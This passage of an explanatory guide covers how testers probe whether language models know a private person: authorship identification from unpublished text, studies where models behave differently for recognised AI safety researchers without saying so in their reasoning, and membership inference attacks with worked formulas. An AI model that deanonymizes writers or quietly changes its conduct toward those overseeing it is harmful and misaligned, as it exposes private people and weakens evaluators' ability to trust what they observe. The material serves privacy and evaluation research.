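For Orla, r is probably lower and unknown, so a blank should change the estimate less. If the product blocks her name, r is zero and the blank changes nothing. The only firm conclusion is that the product didn't reveal the fact in response to these questions.

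A tester who can get token probabilities for chosen text can avoid much of the problem, because measuring the loss on "Orla Venstrup used to build boats" doesn't require the model to answer a question about her. If her name lowers the loss no more than matched invented names do, across several wordings, this is fairly good evidence that the model doesn't associate this fact with her. The Wikipedia results suggest repeating the measurement with the preceding sentences of her newspaper profile in the prompt, and substituting the control names in those same sentences for comparison. Post-training can still have shifted the probabilities.

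A tester who has the full weights can run the same comparison on the base model, if the developer has released it, which removes most of the effect of trained refusals. The tester can also look for a familiarity signal before the model answers. Brzezinka's version separated real Polish subjects from invented ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 across four models, compared with 0.79 for a classifier that used only the spelling of the name. But Brzezinka trained it on subjects with popular Wikipedia pages, and in the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models the score hardly rose with popularity, so a low score for a piano tuner is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned about them.

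Even if all of these tests come back negative, her profile may still have been in the training data.

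## Recognition through writing style and changed behaviour

The probes so far all start from Orla Venstrup's name or a fact about her. A tester can also show the model something she wrote and ask who the author is, or tell the model who is using it and check whether its behaviour changes. Neither test asks the model who she is, so each can reveal signs of recognition that a direct question misses.

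### Naming the author of an unpublished text

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has published a great deal online, tests new models by pasting in her unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. In April 2026, she gave 125 words from a draft about a foreign television series to Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the most likely author (Piper, 2026, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*). ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, two well-known bloggers.

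A political column has relatively few plausible authors, but Opus 4.7 also named Piper as the author of a student's progress report, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify Piper as the author of a fantasy novel. ChatGPT also identified Piper from the review and the application essay.

Claude couldn't identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their real names, but its wrong guesses were close. Given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it named Piper and another member of the channel. People pick up habits of phrasing from their friends, so a model can identify the right group of friends but name the wrong person.

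Less prolific writers got mixed results. Werdmüller, in *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, reports that Claude named him from a few paragraphs about the open social web, one of his regular subjects, but not from his short fiction. Stevens, in *Claude knows who you are*, describes himself as one of the most minor personalities on the internet. For the test, he wrote two paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had hardly mentioned online, and Claude reliably named him. He introduced the paragraphs by saying that another Claude had already identified him, which suggests that the author is somebody the model could know. But Claude never named him when he sent that introduction alone.

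Writing fiction doesn't always hide an author's identity from a model. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who says Claude needed 1,132 words of her unpublished novel to identify her. Other people who tried the test on themselves got only wrong answers. Failures make less interesting posts, so the published reports probably exaggerate how often models identify the author.

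### Controls for an authorship test

A chat product may give the model information about whose account it is. To control for this, Piper used incognito mode with memory off, had a friend repeat the test on his own computer, and ran it again through the API, the interface that programmers use, with no information about her attached. The API test matters because incognito mode may not remove all user information. One reader of her article at first got other writers' names, mostly from a list of favorite authors in the reader's settings, which Claude could still access. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

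Web search must be off, as in a recognition probe, and the text must not be online. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* describes AI agents that identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts by searching the web and comparing evidence. This is a serious threat to privacy, but it is different from a model recognising a writer without searching.

A single answer can also mislead. For *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi, a Finnish researcher who posts on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, ran his tests repeatedly with no memory or system prompt. "Truesight" is users' word for recognizing an author from the writing alone. He used texts he had written after the model's training cutoff and never put online.

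| Text given to Opus 4.7 | Named Järviniemi | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two chat messages, translated into English | 13 of 30 | Kaj Sotala, 17 |
| One of those messages, in Finnish | 4 of 30 | Kaj Sotala, 23 |
| English text about a card game, topic removed | 6 of 6 | none |
| Finnish mathematical proof | 5 of 6 | no specific guess, 1 |

The first two rows count answers with the wrong first name, "Oliver Järviniemi". Sotala is another Finnish writer on LessWrong. A tester who ran the Finnish message once would most likely have got Sotala's name and concluded that the model didn't know Järviniemi, which the last two rows show to be wrong.

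The third row controls for topic. Järviniemi had published code for the card game Goofspiel shortly before the model's cutoff, and Claude sometimes mentioned this as a clue. When he removed the paragraph about the game, Claude still named him every time. With another text, he kept cutting sentences from the end until Claude no longer recognised him. Removing one awkwardly built sentence lowered the score from 6 of 12 to 0 of 12. A drop that large would rarely happen by chance in a single comparison, but he tried several cuts, which makes a chance result more likely.

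The content of a text also affects whom the model names. An Estonian writer whom Claude often named in Järviniemi's tests tried a similar experiment with his own messages, and Claude named him in 7 of 10 runs. When he changed a reference from Estonia to Finland, the guesses split evenly between him and Järviniemi. If a text suggests that its author is a Finn interested in AI, a model may need only slight stylistic cues to choose among the few such people it can name.

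As with the blocked names, a model's own explanation is poor evidence of how it reached an answer. Claude justified one correct answer by telling Piper that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed, but she doubts that they do. Removing a clue and running the test again gives better evidence.

### The author a model names by default

Some models name the same few writers whatever the text. Järviniemi gave Opus 4.7 one sentence with almost no content, about a topic coming up in a conversation with the writer's mother, and insisted on a guess. The most common specific answer was Scott Alexander. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, showed an unpublished post to ten chat models. Five answered Scott Alexander, and only two named Dynomight. Several kept naming Alexander even after the prompt ruled him out.

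A model with this habit will correctly name Alexander as the author of many of his texts without recognizing them. The same worry applies to Piper, because a model may have learned that she is the sort of person who runs this kind of test, as one of her readers suggested. Testers can check for this by counting how often the model names either writer as the author of texts that other people wrote on similar subjects.

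Suppose a tester collects new, unpublished posts from members of the piano-repair forum where Orla writes as "feltandwire". The counts are made up:

| Name the model gives | For that member's own posts | For other members' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| feltandwire | 12 of 30 (40%) | 0 of 300 (under about 1%) | over 40 |
| The forum's most prolific member | 24 of 30 (80%) | 48 of 300 (16%) | 5 |

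The ratio is the number by which an answer multiplies the odds that the named person wrote the text. The model recognizes the prolific member's posts twice as often as Orla's, but an answer naming him is much weaker evidence because he is also its usual guess for everyone else's posts.

### From anecdotes to 15,000 reviews

Claude Opus 4.8 seemed worse than Opus 4.7 at identifying writers from their prose. Users who repeated their tests on Opus 4.8 reported more refusals, and one writer whom Opus 4.7 had usually identified got no correct answers. Another got a correct name once and later a list of twenty wrong ones. The refusals could come from trained caution, a possibility the LessWrong essay *Truesight* raises for authorship too. The wrong names could also reflect real forgetting or a few unlucky runs.

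The decline didn't last, whatever its cause. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave five models 18,677 texts that had either never been public or appeared online after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models had no web access, candidate list or writing samples. The researchers used the API for almost all the tests because in an early run Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had quoted the account owner's email address when naming the author.

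The largest set contained 15,136 anonymous peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3%.

Guessing the same name every time can't explain these results. The average reviewer wrote between four and five of the reviews, so a model that did this would typically be right about 0.03% of the time. Better-known researchers might have written more, but far fewer than half.

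The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, named the author correctly only 5.4% of the time, although its average stated confidence was the highest. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) also found that open-source models did poorly when given only authors' names. So if an open model doesn't recognise a person, a tester can't assume that a leading closed model would also fail to.

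Pseudonyms offered limited protection. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% when the user had posted more than 500 times in the past year. The rate was 79% in a forum for C++ programmers and 13% in one for questions about anthropology. Orla has ten years of posts on one specialized subject, which should make her easier to recognize than an occasional commenter if the developer trained on her forum.

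Reported confidence was more useful here than in the recognition probes described earlier. When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence, which it did for a quarter of its answers, it named the right author 87% of the time. At that confidence, it is probably wrong more often about texts by people who have published little.

### What a correct name shows about the training data

A model that correctly names the author of an unpublished text can't have memorized that text, which suggests that its training data included other texts by or about the author. Desai and colleagues found good indirect evidence that exposure matters. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of the stories by writers it rated as very familiar, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. It identified none of the Reddit accounts that had no earlier activity in the forum being tested. The familiarity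 ratings may partly track general fame, as Li and Shi found for other models, but famous writers also usually have more text online.

The test is less good at showing whether the model learned from the person's own writing or from writing about them. Claude could have learned from other people's pages that Järviniemi is Finnish and took part in mathematics competitions, then used those facts to recognize his proof. Recognizing an unpublished text on an unrelated subject, like Stevens's jiu-jitsu paragraphs, is better evidence that the model learned from the person's own writing.

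For Orla, it also matters which name the model gives. If it answers "feltandwire" for an unpublished post, its training data very likely included some of her forum posts. If it answers "Orla Venstrup", something must also have connected that name to her writing or her subjects, perhaps a signed article or a page linking the two. Neither answer shows which particular documents were in the training data. Testing a collection of her texts directly is a separate method.

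A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen someone, because more reasoning can bring out faint recognition, much as it helps models recall rare facts. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. It barely changed for very familiar users.

### Telling the model who is asking

Recognition can also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with the user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in *User awareness in frontier models* (2026). Claude Code puts a logged-in user's email address into the model's context, so the researchers could vary the apparent user while keeping every question the same. They also named the working folder after the user and added a memory file with their name and either an employer or a short job description.

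They compared 280 identities in four groups of 70:

| Group | Name | Background shown to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Famous people in AI | Real | Their employer or other affiliation |
| Invented people in AI | Invented | The same affiliations as the first group |
| Famous people outside AI | Real | A job, such as racing driver |
| General population | Invented, shared with the second group | An ordinary job |

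The first test checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the names. When asked about the user, it recalled specific public achievements for 61–71% of the famous people if it had their name and background. It hedged more if it had only an email address.

The main experiment used four tasks, with about 100 questions each:

- In self-prediction, Claude chose what it would do in an ethical dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would really act that way.
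- In self-estimation, it gave its chance of solving a hard exam question without trying to solve it.
- In grading, it scored an assistant's answer from 1 to 10.
- In the last task, it responded to requests that could be harmful or innocent, and another model judged how suspicious and how helpful the response was.

Sonnet 4.6 did the grading, and the newer Sonnet 5 did the rest.

### How much the answers changed

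The average effects were small. Compared with the general population, famous people in AI lowered Claude's confidence in its own choices by 1.4 percentage points and its estimated chance of solving a problem by 1.5. Grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10. Claude reasoned before answering more often, by 4 percentage points in self-prediction and 10 on the borderline requests. Its rate of outright refusal was about the same.

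Some individual effects were much larger. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 points, and the share of self-prediction trials in which Claude reasoned rose by 25 percentage points. Average confidence for ordinary identities had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a fall of 5.0 is nearly eight standard deviations. Even the largest of 280 random results should be far smaller. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but had eight of the ten largest overall effects.

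The evidence on suspicion is less consistent. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious, and 14 points more likely to do so for Emily Bender, a linguist. But Askell's figure is the average of an 11-point fall with her published email address and a 3.3-point fall with an address the researchers made up. Ordinary identities varied by about 3 points, so the 3.3-point fall could easily be noise.

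Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with four invented people, two with Anthropic addresses and two with Gmail addresses, on 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Compared with the Gmail users, 22 of the 24 models reported lower confidence to Askell, and 21 or 22 gave lower grades, depending on how the researchers presented the answer. After correction for the number of models, the fall in confidence was statistically significant for 16 models and the fall in grades for 13 or 12. No model showed a significant rise in either.

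The models' written reasoning seldom revealed any of this. Across 14,066 trials with the two Sonnet models, the reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 118 (0.84%). The researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left some mentions out. But with reasoning switched off, the fall in confidence for famous people in AI was still 80–83% of its original size. Across the other models, the share of reasoning traces that mentioned the user ranged from 64% for the older GLM-4.6 to under 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models tested. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among the recent models, at 63%.

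### What the invented colleagues rule out

The second group, invented colleagues with the same affiliations, shows how much of the change came from an Anthropic or university address alone. Their effects went in the same direction but were smaller, so an employer explains part of the average change and the real names add to it. Fame alone doesn't seem to be enough, since famous athletes and entertainers had almost no effect on Claude's confidence.

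The matching left other differences between the names. The invented colleagues' names came from a set of fictional Americans, while the famous group included ten people from Chinese organizations. Some of the average difference could come from what a name suggests about language or nationality. Controls matched on language and nationality, like the controls for Orla's birthplace, would better separate this effect from recognition.

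A replication on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 shows why a large shift for one person doesn't prove that the model recognizes them. The averages moved in the same direction as Claude's, but the order of individuals changed, and Askell fell to 45th. The second-largest overall effect was for an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and the model had presumably never trained on a page about this person's career.

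It is also unclear what the model associates with the real names. When the researchers described invented AI lab employees as testing deployed assistants for misaligned behavior, Claude's confidence fell by 3.8 points, more than it did for the famous group. The effect of a famous researcher's name may therefore come partly from what Claude infers about the user's work. The mechanisms aren't identical, though, because switching off reasoning more than halved the effect of a stated job.

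Even so, Askell's results are good evidence that the weights link something to her name, because the model was given the same employer for her invented colleagues. The results don't show whether this is a fact, an attitude or a vague association, or which texts it came from. Unchanged behaviour shows even less, since Claude could recall the achievements of many actors and athletes without treating their questions differently.

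The method would be of little use for Orla. The average fall for famous people in AI is 1.4 points, which is only about two standard deviations for an individual after 100 questions. If her name had a weaker effect, a tester would need many more questions and a large set of matched names to detect it.

### Anonymous authors and ordinary users

Peer reviewers, whistleblowers and people who post under a pseudonym often rely on nobody having time to compare their writing with everything else online. A leading model can now make a similar comparison from one text, and its user needs no special skill. Removing a name from a document therefore gives little protection to anyone who has written a lot in public. People with little public writing are harder to identify, but they can still be blamed for a text written by someone else in their circle.

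The behavioral effect is harder for a user to notice. Claude gave substantive answers to borderline requests 8.1 points more often for Askell than for the average user, and 13 points less often for Bender. Neither could discover this from one conversation, because each would see only her own answers. Zhong and colleagues found no serious harm in these tasks, but they warn that safety tests with made-up users may miss behavior that appears only with real, recognizable ones.

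Staying logged out would remove an email address from the context, but not the user's writing style. Zhong and colleagues told the models who the user was, so their experiment did not test whether a model that identifies the user from style alone would change its answers in the same way.

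## Testing whether one text was in the training data

A model's ability to recognize Orla Venstrup's name or style doesn't show which texts it learned from, so a tester who wants to know whether one page was in the training data needs membership inference. Suppose the tester has Orla's newspaper profile and a model that returns token probabilities. The main tests all start from the model's loss on the profile but differ in what they compare it with.

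### Scores that need one or two models

One sentence of the profile reads "She built boats before she restored the cinema's piano." Suppose the model gives its ten tokens these losses:

| She | built | boats | before | she | restored | the | cinema | 's | piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The average is 2.1, and suppose the whole profile has the same average. The simplest test flags the profile as a member if

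L(x) < τ

where τ is the threshold.

As the sentences about Mr. Smith showed, a low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict. Subtracting a reference model's loss corrects for this:

L(x) − L_ref(x)

If the reference model's loss on the profile is 2.3, the score is −0.2. It is hard to find an ideal reference model, one trained on the same kind of text but not on the profile. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several reference models and found that most worked poorly, even in combination. Developers tend to collect whatever they can find on the web, so the reference model may have trained on Orla's profile too. Both losses would then be lower, and subtracting one from the other would hide the effect the tester is looking for.

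Some substitutes need no second model. One divides the loss by the text's compressed size, because repetitive text compresses well. Another subtracts the average loss on slightly altered copies of the text.

Min-K% ignores the easy words. It averages the loss over only the K% of tokens that the model found least likely:

Min-K%(x) = average of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over those tokens

With K = 20, the score for the sentence above is the average of the losses on only "cinema" and "boats", (5.0 + 4.1)/2 = 4.55. Almost any model can predict "the", so a low loss on it is weak evidence of membership. Min-K% assumes that a model's highest losses are lower in a text it trained on. An unseen sentence could have the same average loss of 2.1 but contain two words with losses of 6.5, and Min-K% would correctly rank it as less likely to be a member.

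The context-aware membership inference attack (CAMIA) also uses where in the text the low losses occur. Brave, the browser company whose researchers helped develop the method, explains it with Harry Potter in its post *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*. A model given several sentences about Harry Potter will predict "Potter" after "Harry" whether or not it trained on that page. A confident prediction of "Potter" near the start of the text is better evidence of memorization.

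Orla's surname works the same way. Suppose the loss on "Venstrup" is 8.0 at its first appearance in the profile and 0.3 by its third. The drop shows only that the model can copy a name from earlier on the page, so the 0.3 is almost worthless as evidence, while a first loss of 5.0 instead of 8.0 would be interesting. A simple way to capture such a pattern is to fit a line to the token losses,

ℓₜ ≈ a + b·t

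where ℓₜ is the loss on the token at position t. A model that trained on the profile may start with a lower loss, and so have less far to fall. CAMIA combines measurements of how quickly the model's uncertainty drops with corrections for repetition.

### Comparing models trained with and without the page

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, uses many reference models, and some of them have trained on the text in question. The tester trains each one on a random half of a large collection, so that about half of the models see Orla's profile and the rest don't. The tester then computes every model's loss on the profile and fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that saw it and another to the losses of those that didn't. The score is the height of the first curve at the target model's loss ℓ, divided by the height of the second:

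Λ = p(ℓ | trained with the profile) / p(ℓ | trained without it)

If both curves have the same standard deviation σ, this becomes

Λ = exp{ [(ℓ − μ_out)² − (ℓ − μ_in)²] / 2σ² }

where μ_in is the mean loss with the profile and μ_out the mean without it. Say that μ_in is 2.0, μ_out is 2.3 and σ is 0.15. The target model's loss is 2.1, so

Λ = exp[(0.04 − 0.01) / 0.045] = e^0.667 ≈ 1.95

A loss of 2.1 is therefore about twice as likely if the profile was in the training data as it would be if the profile was not. The tester multiplies the prior odds that the profile was in the data by 1.95, which raises a 50% chance to 66% but a 5% chance to only 9%.

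The result also does not meet a strict threshold. A model trained without the profile would have a loss of 2.1 or lower about 9% of the time. To keep false positives at 1% for this text, the tester would have to flag it only when the loss is below about 1.95. Only 37% of models trained on the profile would have a loss that low. The test would therefore give different results for two such models nearly half the time (2 × 0.37 × 0.63 = 47%).

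In this invented example, the two means are two standard deviations apart. If the same were true of every text, LiRA would have an AUC of 0.92. The separation is much smaller for real language models, so the test performs worse on them.

### LiRA at scale

Training even one large language model is expensive, so for years nobody knew whether membership tests did badly on these models because the tests were crude or because there was little to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out. The models used the GPT-2 architecture, had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and were trained on subsets of C4, an open collection of web text. The largest experiment used about 100 million texts. Most attacks used 128 reference models, 64 trained with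 the text in question and 64 without it.

Under typical training conditions, with one pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size, LiRA beat guessing, but its best AUC was only 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.553. If every text behaved alike, an AUC of 0.7 would mean that the mean losses for members and non-members were only about three quarters of a standard deviation apart. A text with the average loss for a member would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which is weak evidence that it was in the training data.

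More reference models wouldn't have helped much. Doubling the number trained on each text from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by 0.2%. Repeating the training data had a larger effect. Training a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744, and the AUC reached 0.797 for another model after ten passes over the data. Membership inference therefore seems to be limited under typical conditions mainly because a single pass over one text among millions changes the model so little.

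Hayes and colleagues then checked whether the verdicts on individual texts were reliable. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on exactly the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data, and attacked each copy with the same reference models. For each text they calculated how often two copies gave different verdicts. If a share q of the copies flag a text, this flip rate is

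2q(1 − q)

It is zero when all the copies agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

The AUC was almost the same for every copy (0.752 ± 0.007), but the verdicts on individual members varied. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the results for 18.4% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. About another 21% had a flip rate of at least 0.4, meaning that between about 28% and 72% of the copies flagged them. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct flags still behaved like coin flips.

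For Orla, this means that even a correct flag can be partly luck. If the developer had shuffled the same documents differently, the test might not have flagged the text. The experiment used a much smaller dataset than usual for a model of that size, which made the test more successful overall, so an unusually weak test can't explain the instability.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about LiRA in general. LiRA's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, fell substantially when developers had taken standard steps to stop models from memorizing and when members were rare. The scores still ranked texts usefully, and the paper recommends using LiRA for ranking rather than for identifying a few members with certainty.

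### A coin flip for each document

A more recent experiment used a real developer's training recipe. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, the smallest model in Ai2's OLMo 2 family. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. Ai2's own run used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, so it served as an almost perfect reference model.

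The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the model had seen neither document before and the inserted one appeared once. Training on a document lowered its loss by an average of 0.022 per token, compared with 0.3 in the LiRA example. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real. It is also small next to the variation between documents:

| Score | AUC |
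|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.52 |
| Min-K% | 0.53 |
| Loss compared with the published model from before this stage | 0.60 |
| Loss compared with a run on the same data in another order | 0.75 |
| Loss compared with the almost perfect reference | 0.77 |

The best of these comparisons caught only 3.8% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If half of the documents tested were members, 79% of the documents it flagged would be members, but if only 5% were, the share would fall to 17%. None of the single-model scores caught more than 1.6% of the members.

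Forum posts were a partial exception. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of text, they caught 52% of the posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, compared with 5.5% of the scientific papers. The posts are short and often follow a formula, so their scores vary less and a small shift is easier to detect. A post Orla wrote as "feltandwire" might therefore be easier to test than the newspaper's profile of her. But the tester would need similar posts that were definitely not in the data, and a reference model very close to the target. Across all text types, the researchers caught 16.5% of members with the almost perfect reference and 2.8% with the published earlier model.

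Membership inference works better on longer texts, up to a point. For scientific papers, scoring the first 4,096 tokens instead of the first 16 raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.73. Scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing. A typical newspaper profile is much shorter than 4,096 tokens.

The experiment also showed that comparing two models can mislead. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted still became easier for the model to predict, by 0.042 per token, because it had trained on so many other papers. This was nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper. Similarly, a model that trained on dozens of the local newspaper's profiles could predict Orla's better than a reference model does, even if hers was not among them. Only a comparison with similar profiles that were not in the training data would reveal this.

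After Banaei and colleagues put both models through Ai2's full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. A tester who can get token probabilities only from the finished assistant is therefore slightly worse off.

### Why earlier tests looked better

In 2023 and 2024, researchers reported much higher scores for weaker tests. The paper that introduced Min-K%, for example, reported an AUC of 0.74 for a Llama model on Wikipedia passages and 0.88 for GPT-3 on excerpts from books. The researchers had no list of the training data, so they counted passages from before the model's training cutoff as members and passages from after it as non-members.

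The test is easier when members and non-members come from different periods, for reasons unrelated to memory. Suppose the members are newspaper profiles from 2015 and the non-members are profiles from 2024. A model trained in 2020 will assign lower probability to mentions of the pandemic's aftermath or of new phones, so its loss will be higher on the newer profiles. Because Orla's 2015 profile reads like others from that year, the test would then flag it as a member even if the developer had left it out of the training data.

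Duan and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They tested the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and trained on the Pile, an open dataset whose creators had set some documents aside at random. With those documents as non-members, five tests did little better than guessing on nearly every type of text. The researchers then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onward, more than three years after the newest member. The AUCs for the largest model were:

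| Test | Non-members set aside at random | Non-members from 2023 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss divided by compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Loss compared with altered copies | 0.520 | 0.626 |

The model and the tests were the same in both columns, so the newer non-members account for the difference.

In *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to separate members from non-members using only counts of common words in each passage, without any output from the language model. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, the Wikipedia benchmark from the Min-K% paper, and 0.94 on BookMIA, the book benchmark. Both are higher than the AUCs that Min-K% had achieved with access to the models.

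The classifier separated the Wikipedia texts mostly by years such as 2014 and 2023. For the books, the words it relied on included "didn" and "wasn", apparently because contractions were formatted differently in the two groups. Another benchmark used old books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and its creators had matched the publication years of members and non-members. The classifier still separated them almost perfectly, because the library's standard text at the beginning and end of each book had changed over time. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of each book, the AUC was still 0.89.

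The researchers counted at least ten new methods whose evidence came from datasets like these. Some of those methods may detect memory, but their published scores can't show that they do. When the researchers tested five of the newer methods on a nearly random split, none did significantly better than guessing.

A similar doubt applies to CAMIA. Brave reports that it raised the share of members detected from 20% to 32%, at a false-positive rate of 1%, for scientific papers and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The papers came from MIMIR, a benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile. One version of MIMIR keeps only the non-members that share few seven-word sequences with the training data, and the word-count classifier reaches an AUC of 0.73 on that version's papers. Brave's post doesn't identify the version used. The filtered version seems more likely, because the older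 tests should detect far fewer than 20% of members on the random split, where the best AUC for this model and these papers was 0.53. CAMIA may still be better than the other methods, since all of them were tested on the same texts, but 32% is probably too optimistic for a real case.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test needs members and non-members that differ only by chance. For Orla's profile, the ideal non-members are other profiles that the same newspaper published in the same years and that the developer left out at random. An outsider can't arrange this once the model is trained. Meeus and colleagues recommend using the random held-out sets that some open developers release, or inserting randomly generated texts before training starts. For any other set, they suggest first running a word-count classifier. If it can separate the two groups, a membership score on them means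 little, and subtler differences may remain even if it can't.

Members and non-members overlap even when the split is random. In the Pile, on average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in a held-out Wikipedia article also appear in the training data. Removing the non-members with the most overlap raises the tests' scores, but it also makes the remaining non-members unusual. For medical papers, this step raised the AUC of the loss test from 0.51 to 0.78. Meeus and colleagues' word-count classifier separated the remaining papers from members with the same AUC, so much of the improvement probably has nothing to do with the model's memory.

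The tester also needs the exact text. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token with a random one in passages that were in the training data, then scored them against a reference model. At a threshold that flagged 10% of unaltered passages from outside the training data, the test flagged fewer than 1% of the altered training passages. A typing or scanning error in the tester's copy of Orla's profile could therefore hide a real match.

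*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) points out that an outsider also can't retrain a closed model with the text left out to see how often the test would still flag that text.

### Quizzing a model that returns only text

Testers can use a multiple-choice quiz on a chat service that returns only text, where none of the tests so far works. In DE-COP, a method from 2024, the model gets four versions of a passage, the original and three paraphrases, and has to pick the original. A model that has trained on the passage should pick the original more often than the 25% expected from guessing. Models often favor one answer position, so the tester asks the question 24 times per passage, once for each order of the options.

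A score above 25% isn't enough, because a model may pick the original without having seen it. Another language model usually writes the paraphrases, and they can sound smoother or blander than a journalist's prose. The tester therefore needs the same quiz on passages that can't have been in the data. Suppose Orla's profile has ten paragraphs, and the newspaper supplies ten from profiles that it wrote but never published:

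| Paragraphs | Questions | Original chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Orla's published profile | 240 | 98 (41%) |
| Unpublished profiles | 240 | 91 (38%) |

The 41% is almost no evidence when compared with 38%, although it looks like strong evidence when compared with 25%. The 24 questions about one paragraph are also far from independent, which weakens the evidence further.

The best-known use of the method is *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), in which Sruly Rosenblat, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss quizzed OpenAI's models on passages from 34 books by O'Reilly Media, a publisher of programming manuals. They compared books published before the models' training cutoff with later ones. On passages behind the publisher's paywall, GPT-4o reached an AUC of 0.82, while GPT-4o mini, a smaller model with the same cutoff, was near 0.5. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably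 trained GPT-4o on the paywalled text.

The comparison uses dates, so it is open to the same objection as WikiMIA. Programming books change quickly, and a model might more easily pick out the original wording in a book about software it knows. Meeus and colleagues had already listed DE-COP among the methods tested on datasets split by date. The result for GPT-4o mini partly answers the objection, because if newer books were harder, the smaller model should have done worse on them too. But it may have been too weak to do the quiz well on any book, in which case its score is little evidence about the effect of dates.

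Even if the result holds up, it can't show that OpenAI took the paywalled text from the publisher, because the text could also have reached the training data through pirated copies or through users who pasted passages into ChatGPT. GPT-4o did worse on the freely available passages, with an AUC of 0.64, although those should have been easier for a web crawler to collect. The sample is small, and O'Reilly, one of the researchers, founded the company whose books they tested. The conclusion may still be right, but the study is better evidence about a publisher's catalog than about any single page in it.

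Testers can also give the model the opening of a passage, collect many continuations, and measure how much of the original wording the continuations reproduce. More continuations make the test more accurate, but it works less well on GPT-4o than on older OpenAI models. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) proposes another quiz for models that return only text.

A test is unlikely to show whether Orla's profile was in the training data. A single appearance has only a slight effect even on the token losses, and a quiz discards most of that information by reducing each answer to a choice among four options. A tester would get more evidence from pooling many of her texts than from refining the test on one.

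## From single texts to a person, and from inference to proof

A membership test on one of Orla Venstrup's forum posts gives almost no evidence. But she has posted for ten years, and a developer who collected the forum probably collected hundreds of her posts. A difference too small to notice in one post may show up in the average of hundreds.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a made-up score is, on average, 0.1 standard deviations higher for members than for non-members. In a single text, chance variation hides the difference. When the tester averages the scores of n independent texts, the chance variation shrinks by a factor of √n, while the difference between members and non-members stays the same. The separation, in standard deviations, is then

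d = 0.1 · √n

If the scores follow bell curves and the developer used either all of the texts or none, the test improves like this:

| Texts averaged | Separation | AUC | True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 900 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 75% |

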